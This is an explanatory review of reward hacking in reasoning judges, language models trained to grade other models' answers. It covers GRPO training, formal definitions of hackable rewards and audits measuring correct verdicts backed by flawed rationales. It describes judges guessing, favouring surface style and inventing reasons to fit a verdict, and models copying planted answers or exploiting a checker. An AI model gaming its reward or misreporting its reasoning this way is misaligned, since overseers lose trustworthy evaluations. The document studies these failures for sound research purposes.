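# Reward hacking in reasoning judges: guessed verdicts, surface style, and gated rewards

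## How a reasoning judge is trained and what counts as gaming the reward

A reasoning judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes out its reasons, and ends with a verdict, usually that answer A or answer B is better. Developers use such judges to grade the output of other language models, either to compare finished systems or to train new ones. Many judges are themselves trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rule scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The rule usually rewards a verdict that matches a human label and ignores the written reasons, which researchers call the rationale or critique. A judge can therefore earn the reward without examining the answers properly, which is a form of reward hacking. To counter this, several research groups have proposed gated rewards, which withhold some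 or all of the reward unless a condition is met, such as a sound rationale.

### Why developers want judges that write reasons

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run unit tests on code or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these checks need a reference answer or an exact specification, which many tasks lack. A unit test can't determine, for example, whether a message of condolence is kind. People can judge this, but their time is expensive and they disagree with one another, so developers train a model to predict which answer people would prefer.

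Older reward models return only a score, with no explanation. They are trained on pairs of answers in which a human has chosen one over the other. Training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the model's score for the preferred answer, r⁻ is its score for the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as r⁺ increases relative to r⁻. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, argue that compressing many human considerations into one score pushes these models towards relying on features that happen to correlate with quality, such as length and formatting.

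A reasoning judge, also called a generative reward model (GenRM or GRM), writes its rationale first, and a simple program then reads the verdict from the end of the text. According to Liu and colleagues, judges typically outperform models that output only a number on some reasoning tasks when both are built on the same base model, though judges are slower to run. People can also inspect the rationale, but the written reasons may have had nothing to do with the verdict.

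### One training step

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a short email telling a landlord that the heating has been off since Monday and there is a baby in the flat, and requesting a repair. Answer A has a subject line and three tidy paragraphs, gives both facts and asks for a visit. Answer B is a single block of text that complains about the cold since Monday but leaves out the baby and doesn't ask for anything. A human annotator prefers A, so the dataset records the label "A". In some datasets, the annotator also writes down why.

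The judge in training now produces several outputs for this pair, say eight. Because sampling is random, the rationales differ and the verdicts may too. Each output earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is A and 0 if it is B. This is the outcome-only reward. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning on this reward the dominant way to train judges. The reward does not use any written explanation the annotator may have left.

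The next step turns rewards into advantages, which set the direction and strength of the update. The common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of outputs in the group (eight in the example), rᵢ is the reward of output i, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards, and Âᵢ is the advantage of output i. A positive advantage means that the output beat its group's average, and the update makes its tokens (the word fragments that make it up) more probable, while a negative advantage makes them less probable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for judges. To keep training stable, it caps how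 much a single step can gain from changing any one token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

Suppose six of the eight outputs choose A and two choose B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each output that chose A gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each that chose B gets about −1.73. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. If an output correctly noted that B forgets the baby but still chose B for its brevity, the update discourages the correct remark along with the wrong verdict. In an output that chose A, the update reinforces a worthless reason as strongly as a good one. Hong and colleagues make the related criticism that the verdict depends on both which criterion the judge chooses and how carefully it applies it, and a single score for the whole output cannot separate the two.

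If all eight outputs choose A, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, however much the eight rationales differ in quality. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all samples are right or nearly all are wrong. If only one of the eight verdicts is correct, that output's advantage is about +2.65, more than four times the +0.58 above, even though on a hard pair the verdict may well be correct by luck.

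None of this requires GRPO. Lai and colleagues trained their judges with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of using a group average. Their baseline judge still received 1 for a matching verdict and 0 otherwise.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. A well-known example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and circled endlessly to collect power-ups when it should have followed the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They distinguish the proxy reward, which training measures, from the true reward, which stands for what the designer wants. Let π be a policy, meaning the model in training considered as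 a way of choosing outputs, and let J(π) be the reward it collects on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A change from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but leaves the designer worse off. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's values. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 2 on the owner's values.

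Whether a judge is gaming its reward depends on what the developer wants it to do. If the developer only wants verdicts that agree with human labels, on pairs much like the training pairs, then the outcome-only reward already measures that goal, and a judge that gives bad reasons for correct verdicts is not reward hacking. Gaming becomes possible when the intended task includes finding what actually separates the two answers. Developers have good reason to include this, because people read the rationale as an explanation, and because the judge will later meet answers unlike those in its training data, where a shortcut that used to match the labels may stop matching them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on labels alone produces reward models that score well on fixed test sets but guide the training of other models badly. This causal claim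 needs its own experiments.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking differently, as a policy earning less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. For a judge, the natural base policy is the same model before training. By this definition, a judge that was careless before training and stays equally careless has only failed to improve, not learned to game its reward.

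*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes omissions and artifacts in the measured objective as openings for reward hacking. The outcome-only reward omits the rationale, so a judge whose verdict matches the label loses no reward for a bad rationale. The reward also inherits artifacts from the human labels. In many pairs the better answer is also the longer or neater one, so a judge that looks only at neatness will often agree with the annotator.

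### Guessing, judging by style, and reasons made to fit

The landlord emails illustrate three ways a judge can earn the reward without properly evaluating the emails. In each, the judge chooses A, matches the label and receives the same +0.58 as an output that identifies the missing repair request.

A judge is guessing when it reaches a verdict without examining what decides the case. Its rationale might be "Both emails address the heating problem, but A is the stronger response overall," which would suit almost any pair of emails. With two possible verdicts, a random guess matches the label half the time.

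A judge that relies on surface style compares the responses, but on the wrong features. It might write, "A has a subject line and short paragraphs and sounds more professional." This is true of the two emails but irrelevant, because B would be just as useless to the tenant with a subject line. If B had the tidy layout and A were a single block of text, with their content unchanged, the judge would switch its verdict.

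The judge can also choose A first, on whatever basis, and then produce reasons to fit. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization. For example, the judge might write "A shows more urgency by giving the landlord until Friday", which sounds like evidence, but A contains no deadline. If the judge had chosen B, it would have written an equally fluent case for B. This can happen even when the model writes its verdict last, because it may have settled on the verdict before writing the reasons.

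The categories overlap because guessing and style-judging concern where a verdict comes from, while fitted reasons concern where the rationale comes from. A single output can therefore be a guess with an invented justification. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward based on outcomes gives a correct answer the same score whether it was reached by rigorous deduction or by a poor heuristic with fabricated reasoning added. They classify the amplification of surface features separately, as a simpler kind of exploitation.

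Real transcripts are harder to sort than invented ones. In one example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred answer B, mainly because A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because it used emoji, labelled its options clearly and included the phrase "Under 100 Characters". The model treated that phrase as evidence and gave no sign of having counted. None of its reasons matched any of the annotators' four points, whereas the larger model o3 reached the same verdict and matched three. This is a clear example of judging by style, but it is a single selected case and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on verdicts produced the habit.

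In a more ambiguous example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a judge compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred A for its structure, but the human critique said that B contained historical errors. The text alone doesn't show whether the judge considered only structure or already favoured A and cited structure as a plausible-sounding reason.

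Some researchers infer how a judge reached its verdict from the reasons it writes. Wang, Liu and colleagues label individual reasons with seven kinds of flaw, including "Style Only", "Unfalsifiable" and "Single-Sided Praise", where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. They take frequent one-sided praise as a sign that the judge picks the winner first. That is plausible, but a judge could also compare the answers internally and write down only the winner's merits. Changing the answers and checking whether the verdict changes is a stronger test than reading the rationale.

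### Gaming by the judge and gaming of the judge

So far, we have described gaming by the judge during its own training. A developer may then use the trained judge's verdicts to train a second model, the writer, which produces answers and can game the judge. If the judge favours bulleted lists, the writer gets more reward for producing them, whether or not they help the reader. Wang, Tian and colleagues call exploitation of a grader's blind spots "evaluator-level". In such experiments, "policy" means the writer, whereas in research on training judges it means the judge.

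The two problems are connected because a writer can exploit the same cues that earned the judge its reward. Lai and colleagues argue that this happens, and that the writer amplifies the judge's spurious cues instead of improving its answers. Either problem can also occur alone. A judge that never went through reinforcement learning may have preferences that a writer can exploit. And if a judge reaches its verdicts on sound grounds but explains those grounds badly, a writer can exploit it much less than its rationales would suggest.

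### "Deceptive alignment" and "spurious correctness"

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict reached for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", citing earlier work on AI risk in which the term has a much more specific meaning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used it for a hypothetical model that has its own goal, understands that training will modify it if it scores badly, and behaves well to preserve that goal. In their toy example, a robot on a small grid has the goal of reaching corner B, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. It goes to A during training and to B afterwards.

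They list three conditions: the model must have an objective that extends across updates to its parameters, have some understanding of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. A judge can prefer emoji without meeting any of these conditions. Ordinary training on a reward that ignores reasons is enough to explain that preference, and the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues compare a judge's reasons with human reasons, which reveals nothing about hidden goals. The two ideas share one feature, which is that good behaviour on the measured score conceals an underlying difference, and this is presumably why Wang, Liu and colleagues used the phrase.

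Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with an unsound rationale "spurious correctness". In their example, a person who froze during a presentation wants comfort. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer, but explains that its bulleted list makes it easier to scan. "Spurious correctness" is the better term for what these experiments measure because it describes a mismatch that a reader can check against the answers and attributes no intent to the judge.

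## Theory: why a reward for correct verdicts pays for guessing and for judging by style

A judge can easily reach a correct verdict without sound reasoning because it has only two verdicts to choose from. Wang, Wang and colleagues base their argument against the outcome-only reward on this fact. A random choice between A and B matches the label half the time, whereas a random guess at an open numerical problem almost never hits the right number. A correct verdict is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct numerical answer.

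### How much a correct verdict reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, puts a number on the difference:

$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{guess}\mid\text{correct})} = \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{guess})}\times\frac{s}{g}$$

Here s is the chance that careful work gives the correct answer, and g is the chance that a guess does. Suppose half of a model's outputs come from careful work, which succeeds 75% of the time, and half are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, s/g is 750, and about 99.9% of the correct outputs come from careful work. With two possible verdicts, s/g is 1.5, and that share falls to 60%.

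A large answer space protects only against blind guessing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on open maths problems but planted the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. The models learned to copy it, and a small model trained this way failed when the researchers removed or changed the ID. In another version, the answer checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their final answer. The risk of reward hacking depends on how easily an output can earn the reward without the intended work, and two-way verdicts make this easy even without a planted clue.

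Mathematics also has questions with two possible answers, such as true/false problems. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, developers usually drop them from the training data or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. Neither remedy suits pairwise judging, where every question has two possible answers. Dropping them would empty the dataset, and rewriting them would require an open-ended answer to check against, but the label is only a letter.

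Guessing still earns rewards when the judge gives scores instead of picking an answer. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from Meta for training judges by reinforcement learning, includes a version in which the judge scores each answer and the higher score counts as the verdict. The judge can give many different scores, but the reward depends only on which is higher, so two random scores succeed about half the time.

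### Three behaviours under the outcome-only reward

In an invented example, tossing a coin matches the human label on 50% of pairs, always choosing the neater answer matches it on 70%, and carefully checking both answers against the request matches it on 75%. Careful checking falls well short of 100% because annotators make mistakes and disagree, and because the judge misreads some answers.

Within a group, GRPO gives every correct verdict the same advantage, whichever behaviour produced it, so one behaviour is rewarded more than another only if it is right more often. The neatness rule earns 0.20 more reward than coin-tossing on average, and careful checking adds only another 0.05. A judge that never reads for content can therefore get four-fifths of the improvement that careful checking gives over coin-tossing.

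The extra 0.05 is also hard to detect. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, then in 1,000 pairs both are right on 525 and both are wrong on 75, so they earn the same reward on 600 pairs. On the other 400, careful checking is right 225 times and the neatness rule 175 times. About 46 verdicts from each method are enough for the gap between neatness and coin-tossing to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The gap between careful checking and neatness requires about 640 verdicts from each to reach the same threshold.

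GRPO's division by the standard deviation can even reverse such a small preference. Take a group in which four outputs go by neatness and four check carefully, and three of the careful ones are right:

- If the neater answer is better, seven of the eight verdicts are correct. Each neatness output gets +0.38, while the careful outputs average −0.38, because the single wrong verdict gets −2.65.
- If the neater answer is worse, only three verdicts are correct. The careful outputs average +0.77 and the neatness outputs −0.77.

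When the neater answer is better on 70% of pairs, outputs that judge by neatness get an average advantage of about +0.03, even though they are right less often than careful ones. This reversal is fragile, because if the number of correct careful verdicts varies randomly around an average of three, careful checking comes out ahead again, but only by about +0.01.

In the example so far, the judge already checks well. Wang, Joshi and colleagues start from the premise that exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task. If a judge's early attempts at careful checking are right only 65% of the time, judging by neatness earns more reward on average. Each update then makes careful checking rarer, so the judge gets fewer chances to improve at it.

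Even a judge that checks everything first can earn more reward by adding a style rule. Suppose its 75% accuracy comes from settling half the pairs correctly and guessing at random on the rest. If it instead chooses the neater answer on those undecided pairs, and that is right 70% of the time there too, its accuracy rises to 85%. But the judge now has a reason to present a choice based on neatness as a finding about content.

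### Why style predicts human labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues offer an idealized model of human preference in which an answer's quality is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, coherence, politeness and length. The weights depend on the request, so accuracy counts far more than politeness for a factual question. The label records only which answer was preferred, not the features or their weights.

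In the landlord example, answer A has both the repair request and the tidier layout. An annotator who cared only about the request and one who cared only about layout would both choose A, so the label fits either set of weights. Training data can distinguish them only if it includes pairs in which the features conflict, such as a tidy email with no request and a messy one that asks for a visit. In the invented example, only the 30% of pairs where the neater answer is worse count against the neatness rule.

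Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that if a large share of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a reward model that returns only a score may give those features more weight everywhere, including on requests where they don't matter. They think judges that write reasons are harder to mislead, because they have to identify what matters in each pair of answers. But this protection depends on the written reasons actually determining the verdict, and rewarding only correct verdicts doesn't ensure that they do.

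The correlation between style and labels has at least two plausible causes. If annotators like neatness for its own sake, the labels partly reflect style, and a judge can match them by learning the same preference. Wang, Tian and colleagues mention that authoritative tone and formatting consistently won human approval, though they give no figures. Style can also predict labels when annotators ignore it, because a more capable model may write answers that are both more accurate and better laid out.

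How strongly style correlates with the correct verdict depends on how developers build the pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on about 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 of them, drawn from real chatbot requests, a language model produced the rejected answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 were maths problems, and the rejected answer failed to reach the known solution. A rule that picks the neater answer should do worse on such pairs than on ordinary human preferences, since an answer to the wrong question can be as tidy as an answer to the right one. The pairs may still contain other clues to the correct verdict.

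### Whether lucky guesses average out

One objection is that lucky guesses are only noise, because reinforcement learning averages over many thousands of outputs, and a judge that guesses right on one pair will guess wrong on another.

This is correct for pure coin tosses. Measured against a baseline of 0.5, 1,000 coin-toss verdicts earn a total of about zero, give or take 16. In groups that also contain better judging, coin tosses earn less than the average, so training discourages them. Luck still makes the useful signal harder to pick out, and Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this noise impairs learning. The noise does not by itself push the judge towards guessing.

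The reply fails for any rule that correlates with the label. Against the same baseline, 1,000 verdicts based on neatness earn about +200, give or take 14. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, while the random part grows only with its square root, so averaging makes the reward for neatness more reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe spurious successes as noise, but also warn that a judge may learn to exploit spurious correlations. This second problem is more serious because a larger dataset of the same kind won't fix it.

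A real judge is also unlikely to guess uniformly at random. A model that has not examined the answers still has biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, and training can strengthen a bias that happens to earn reward.

### Two adjustments to the reward

Penalizing wrong verdicts to make guessing risky should change nothing under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. For example, if correct verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones −1, a group of eight with six correct verdicts has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. The advantages are +0.58 for correct verdicts and −1.73 for wrong ones, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

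Whitehouse and colleagues tried a penalty when training a judge with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a large set of human preferences went from 60.3% to 60.0%. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on a smaller test of 350 pairs and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on another of 205 pairs. They read the overall result as a marginal loss. If they used standard GRPO and only two reward values, the penalty cannot explain these shifts, and chance variation in training probably does. Gaps of a few points between single training runs on small tests are therefore hard to interpret.

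The other adjustment targets position bias, the tendency of a verdict to change when the two answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. In their consistency reward, the judge earns 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Applied to the invented example, with the better answer equally likely to come first or second, the average rewards are:

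| Behaviour | Reward for one verdict | Reward only if right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coin toss for each order | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always choosing the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choosing the neater answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful checking, same verdict in both orders | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Careful checking, independent mistakes in each order | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The both-order reward works well against independent guessing and gives nothing for always choosing the first answer. But choosing the neater answer earns as much as before, because the same answer is neater in either order. Even a worthless rule, such as choosing whichever answer contains more commas, would still earn 0.50 if it were right half the time, because it gives the same verdict both times. If careful checking makes fresh mistakes in each order, it now earns less than the neatness rule, because its verdicts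 are less stable.

On a test set of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the base 8B model, before any training as a judge, changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Random guessing would change it on 50%. Training on both orders with the ordinary reward lowered this to 36.8%, and the both-order reward lowered it to 28.7%. Compared with the ordinary reward, the both-order reward also raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, but accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. Either better checking or firmer reliance on a cue in the answers could explain the greater consistency. The scores Whitehouse and colleagues report for their main judges match the versions trained without the both-order reward.

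They also trained a judge that scores each answer separately, which removes position bias. It was right on 53.8% of these pairs and gave tied scores on 9.4%, while the best pairwise judge of the same size was right on 43.9%. But scoring answers separately does not stop a judge from rewarding neat formatting.

### What the formal definition implies for any imperfect reward

Skalse and colleagues proved a result that limits how far a better-designed reward can close these gaps. If policies can vary freely, some change of policy will always raise one of two rewards and lower the other, unless the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. "Vary freely" means roughly that the set of policies includes one whose probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction. A useful but imperfect proxy is therefore always hackable in principle.

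The proof rests on the average reward being a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F^π(s, a) measures how often policy π does so, with later steps counting for less if the designer discounts them. For a judge, the situation can be the pair of answers and the action can be the whole written output. Because the sum is linear in F^π, each reward has a fixed direction in which policies improve. If two rewards have different directions, some small change to a policy raises its total on one and lowers its total on the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) expresses the same idea with gradients, which give the direction of steepest increase at each point.

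The three invented behaviours show why free variation matters. Suppose the developer values only correct verdicts that come from careful checking. Careful checking then has a true value of 0.75, while tossing a coin and judging by neatness have a true value of 0. If the judge could only choose one of the three, the outcome-only reward would be safe, since no switch that raised the reward would lower the true value. But a language model can mix behaviours. A judge that checks carefully on three-quarters of its outputs and tosses a coin on the rest has an average reward of 0.6875 and a true value of 0.56. If it switches entirely to neatness, its reward rises to 0.70 and its true value falls to 0.

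Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is a useful, imperfect proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement omitted: the policies' values of F^π must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward rises in one direction, rises in the other or stays flat, so a proxy that isn't flat either agrees completely with the true reward or contradicts it. The guarantee helps little when training a judge, because training adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite list. Considering only judges that already score well doesn't help either, because the impossibility result still holds for all policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score. The impossibility result also applies to gated rewards, unless they reproduce the developer's ranking exactly.

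Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking, so the theorem does not predict that a given training run will go wrong. They call their definition "arguably too strict." It counts any reversed pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals that lose little true reward, or weigh each by how likely training is to encounter it.

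*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the base-policy test in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict. The test covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and such a proxy fails only if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the base. If the judge in the example can only mix the three behaviours, the reward passes this test, because always checking carefully gets the most reward. But a training run that starts from the mixed judge and settles on judging by neatness still counts as reward hacking, because the judge ends with a lower true reward than it started with. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the judge gets better at careful checking compared with how quickly it learns to rely on neatness.

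## Audits: how often judges are right for the wrong reasons

Theory shows that a judge can earn its reward with worthless reasons, but not how often existing judges do so. Three teams, two of them at Alibaba, published audits measuring this in January and February 2026. Each team took pairs of answers with known human verdicts, asked judges for a verdict and a rationale, and compared the rationale with a reference. All three used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators compare answers to general, coding, scientific and multilingual requests and explain their preferences. The teams define a match differently, and their results for one judge differ by a factor of two.

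### Similarity to the core points of a human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues have a language model extract the core arguments from the human critique and from the judge's rationale, leaving out quibbles. The model then measures how far the two sets overlap, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P, or precision, is the share of the judge's points that match a human point. R, or recall, is the share of human points that the judge found. In the landlord example, suppose the human critique makes two core points, that email B leaves out the baby and that it has no request for a repair. A judge that mentions the missing request and the tidy layout has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.5. When the team later used this score in training, a rationale had to score above 0.5 to pass, so this one would fail.

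They chose the measure after a test on 49 rationales that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether each rationale was correct, it agreed with the label on 36. When it instead compared core points with the human critique, the resulting F1 score matched the label on 45. A variant that used all the points and measured only recall matched on 46. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly, agreed with the label on 13, which is worse than chance.

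The test gives good reason to compare a rationale with a human critique instead of asking a model for its own assessment. It can't show which of the better variants is more accurate, because their scores differ by only one rationale. A score of 45 out of 49 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 81% to 97%, and when a method is chosen for its score on a sample, that score tends to overstate its accuracy.

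On HelpSteer3's validation set, the team found flawed rationales behind 44.24% of the correct verdicts from RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the rationales in this audit, including its own.

Their summary gives a range of 20–30% of correct verdicts, but two of these three figures are higher. The range probably describes a share of all verdicts instead. The three judges were right on 65.0%, 80.4% and 82.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and multiplying each judge's flaw rate by its accuracy gives 29%, 27% and 21% of all verdicts, which fits the range. The original, higher figures measure how often a correct verdict came with a flawed rationale.

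### Rationale Consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues compare reasons one at a time. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into separate points, keeping only specific faults in the answers and dropping praise, vague remarks and contradictions. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each, 4.37 on average. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, up to a fixed number such as five. An evaluator model scores how well the judge's list covers each of the annotators' points, from 0 if the point is missing or only vaguely expressed to 1 for a full match. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one point, so a single broad complaint can't match several.

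The average over all pairs is the judge's Rationale Consistency:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

This is recall with partial credit, where N is the number of pairs, S⁽ᵏ⁾ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows on pair k, and |R_h⁽ᵏ⁾| is the number of human points for that pair.

Both models chose B on the advertisements for Tips, but o3-mini scores 0 and o3 scores 0.75. The annotators listed four points: the missing product name, the broken limit, A's use of hashtags, and B's omission of the idea of playing in advance. Of these, o3 missed only the hashtags. Because B's omission is a fault in the winning answer, a judge that lists only the loser's faults can't score 1 on this pair.

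The same gap appears across the 19 models tested on the benchmark. o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro on that measure, despite comparable accuracy. Even the best models scored only about 0.4, which is equivalent to finding two out of five human points on a pair.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean 60% of the reasons were wrong. The average includes pairs on which the judge chose the wrong answer. A judge that identifies the decisive fault but misses four lesser ones scores 0.2, even though its verdict is well founded. A list of five reasons also can't cover every point when humans gave six or seven.

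It is also unclear how well a person would score. In one worked example, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The reference list combines three annotators' comments into three criticisms of one answer: it makes an unsupported claim that Geoffrey Howe called himself "mesmerized", doesn't directly reject the user's premise, and digresses about metaphor. The third annotator made only the first criticism and so would have scored about one-third. One example can't show the human average, but it suggests that 0.4 may be closer to ordinary human performance than it looks.

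### Spurious Correctness and the F-Score

Lai and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how often a judge is right for the wrong reasons. For each pair of answers, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale. On HelpSteer3 it merges the annotators' comments, but on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference it is told only which answer won. Gemini 3 Pro then identifies the decisive factors in the reference, checks the judge's rationale for them, and returns a pass (v = 1) or a fail (v = 0). A vague statement such as "A is more detailed" fails if the reference names a specific error.

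If l̂ is the judge's verdict, l is the label and N is the number of pairs, the two measures are:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\#\{\hat{l}=l,\ v=0\}}{\#\{\hat{l}=l\}} \qquad\qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{\#\{\hat{l}=l,\ v=1\}}{N}$$

Spurious Correctness (S-Corr) is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails. The F-Score, short for Fidelity Score, is the share of all pairs on which both verdict and rationale pass, so it equals verdict accuracy multiplied by (1 − S-Corr). It has nothing to do with the F1 score above. These are some of the results on HelpSteer3, in percent:

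| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious Correctness | F-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
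| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |

Verdict accuracy varies by less than five points in this table, while Spurious Correctness varies by more than fifty. RRM-32B, a specialized judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, is right about as often as Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size, but its reasons fail far more often. The two started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Later sections cover the judges that Lai and colleagues trained and their test of whether the F-Score predicts how useful a judge is for training other models.

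The rates also depend on the dataset. RRM-32B's Spurious Correctness falls to 36.7% on RewardBench 2, which includes many questions about facts, maths and safety, and rises to 62.4% on PPE-Preference. Qwen3-14B's rate is 20.1% on RewardBench 2 and 36.9% on PPE-Preference.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering give sounder rationales. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rationales are less sound with extended reasoning on all three datasets. On HelpSteer3, its Spurious Correctness is 29.5% with extended reasoning and 24.9% without.

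### How far to trust the measurements

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded the matches and had the lowest Spurious Correctness on every dataset (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%). Its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself, because a model that compares the same two answers twice will probably list similar faults both times. This affects comparisons between other models less, although a judge that tends to list similar faults to Gemini's may still benefit.

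Lai and colleagues tested the checker by having people grade 53 rationales from Qwen3-14B against the same references. Gemini's grades agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.90. This is evidence that the matching step works for one judge, but not that the references were right, because the human graders used them too.

The references are weakest where Gemini 3 Pro was given only the label. It was told to explain why the labelled winner was better and, if there was no material difference, to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. The references for those pairs are therefore themselves reasons made to fit a verdict. As a judge on PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the label on only 62.7% of pairs, so on more than a third of them it had to argue for an answer it would not have chosen. The HelpSteer3 figures deserve more weight because their references start from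 human comments.

All three audits can also fail a judge for giving a good reason that the reference lacks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail, which suggests that the deciding reasons are fairly objective. That argument relies on the scores it is meant to defend, and models might agree because they share habits. In the Thatcher example, GPT-5 mentioned Douglas Hurd, the politician the user presumably had in mind. The human comments also contained the correct first name, but the step that splits comments into points discarded it as extraneous. GPT-5 still scored 1 because Rationale Consistency doesn't penalize extra reasons, but a measure that includes precision could have given it a lower score.

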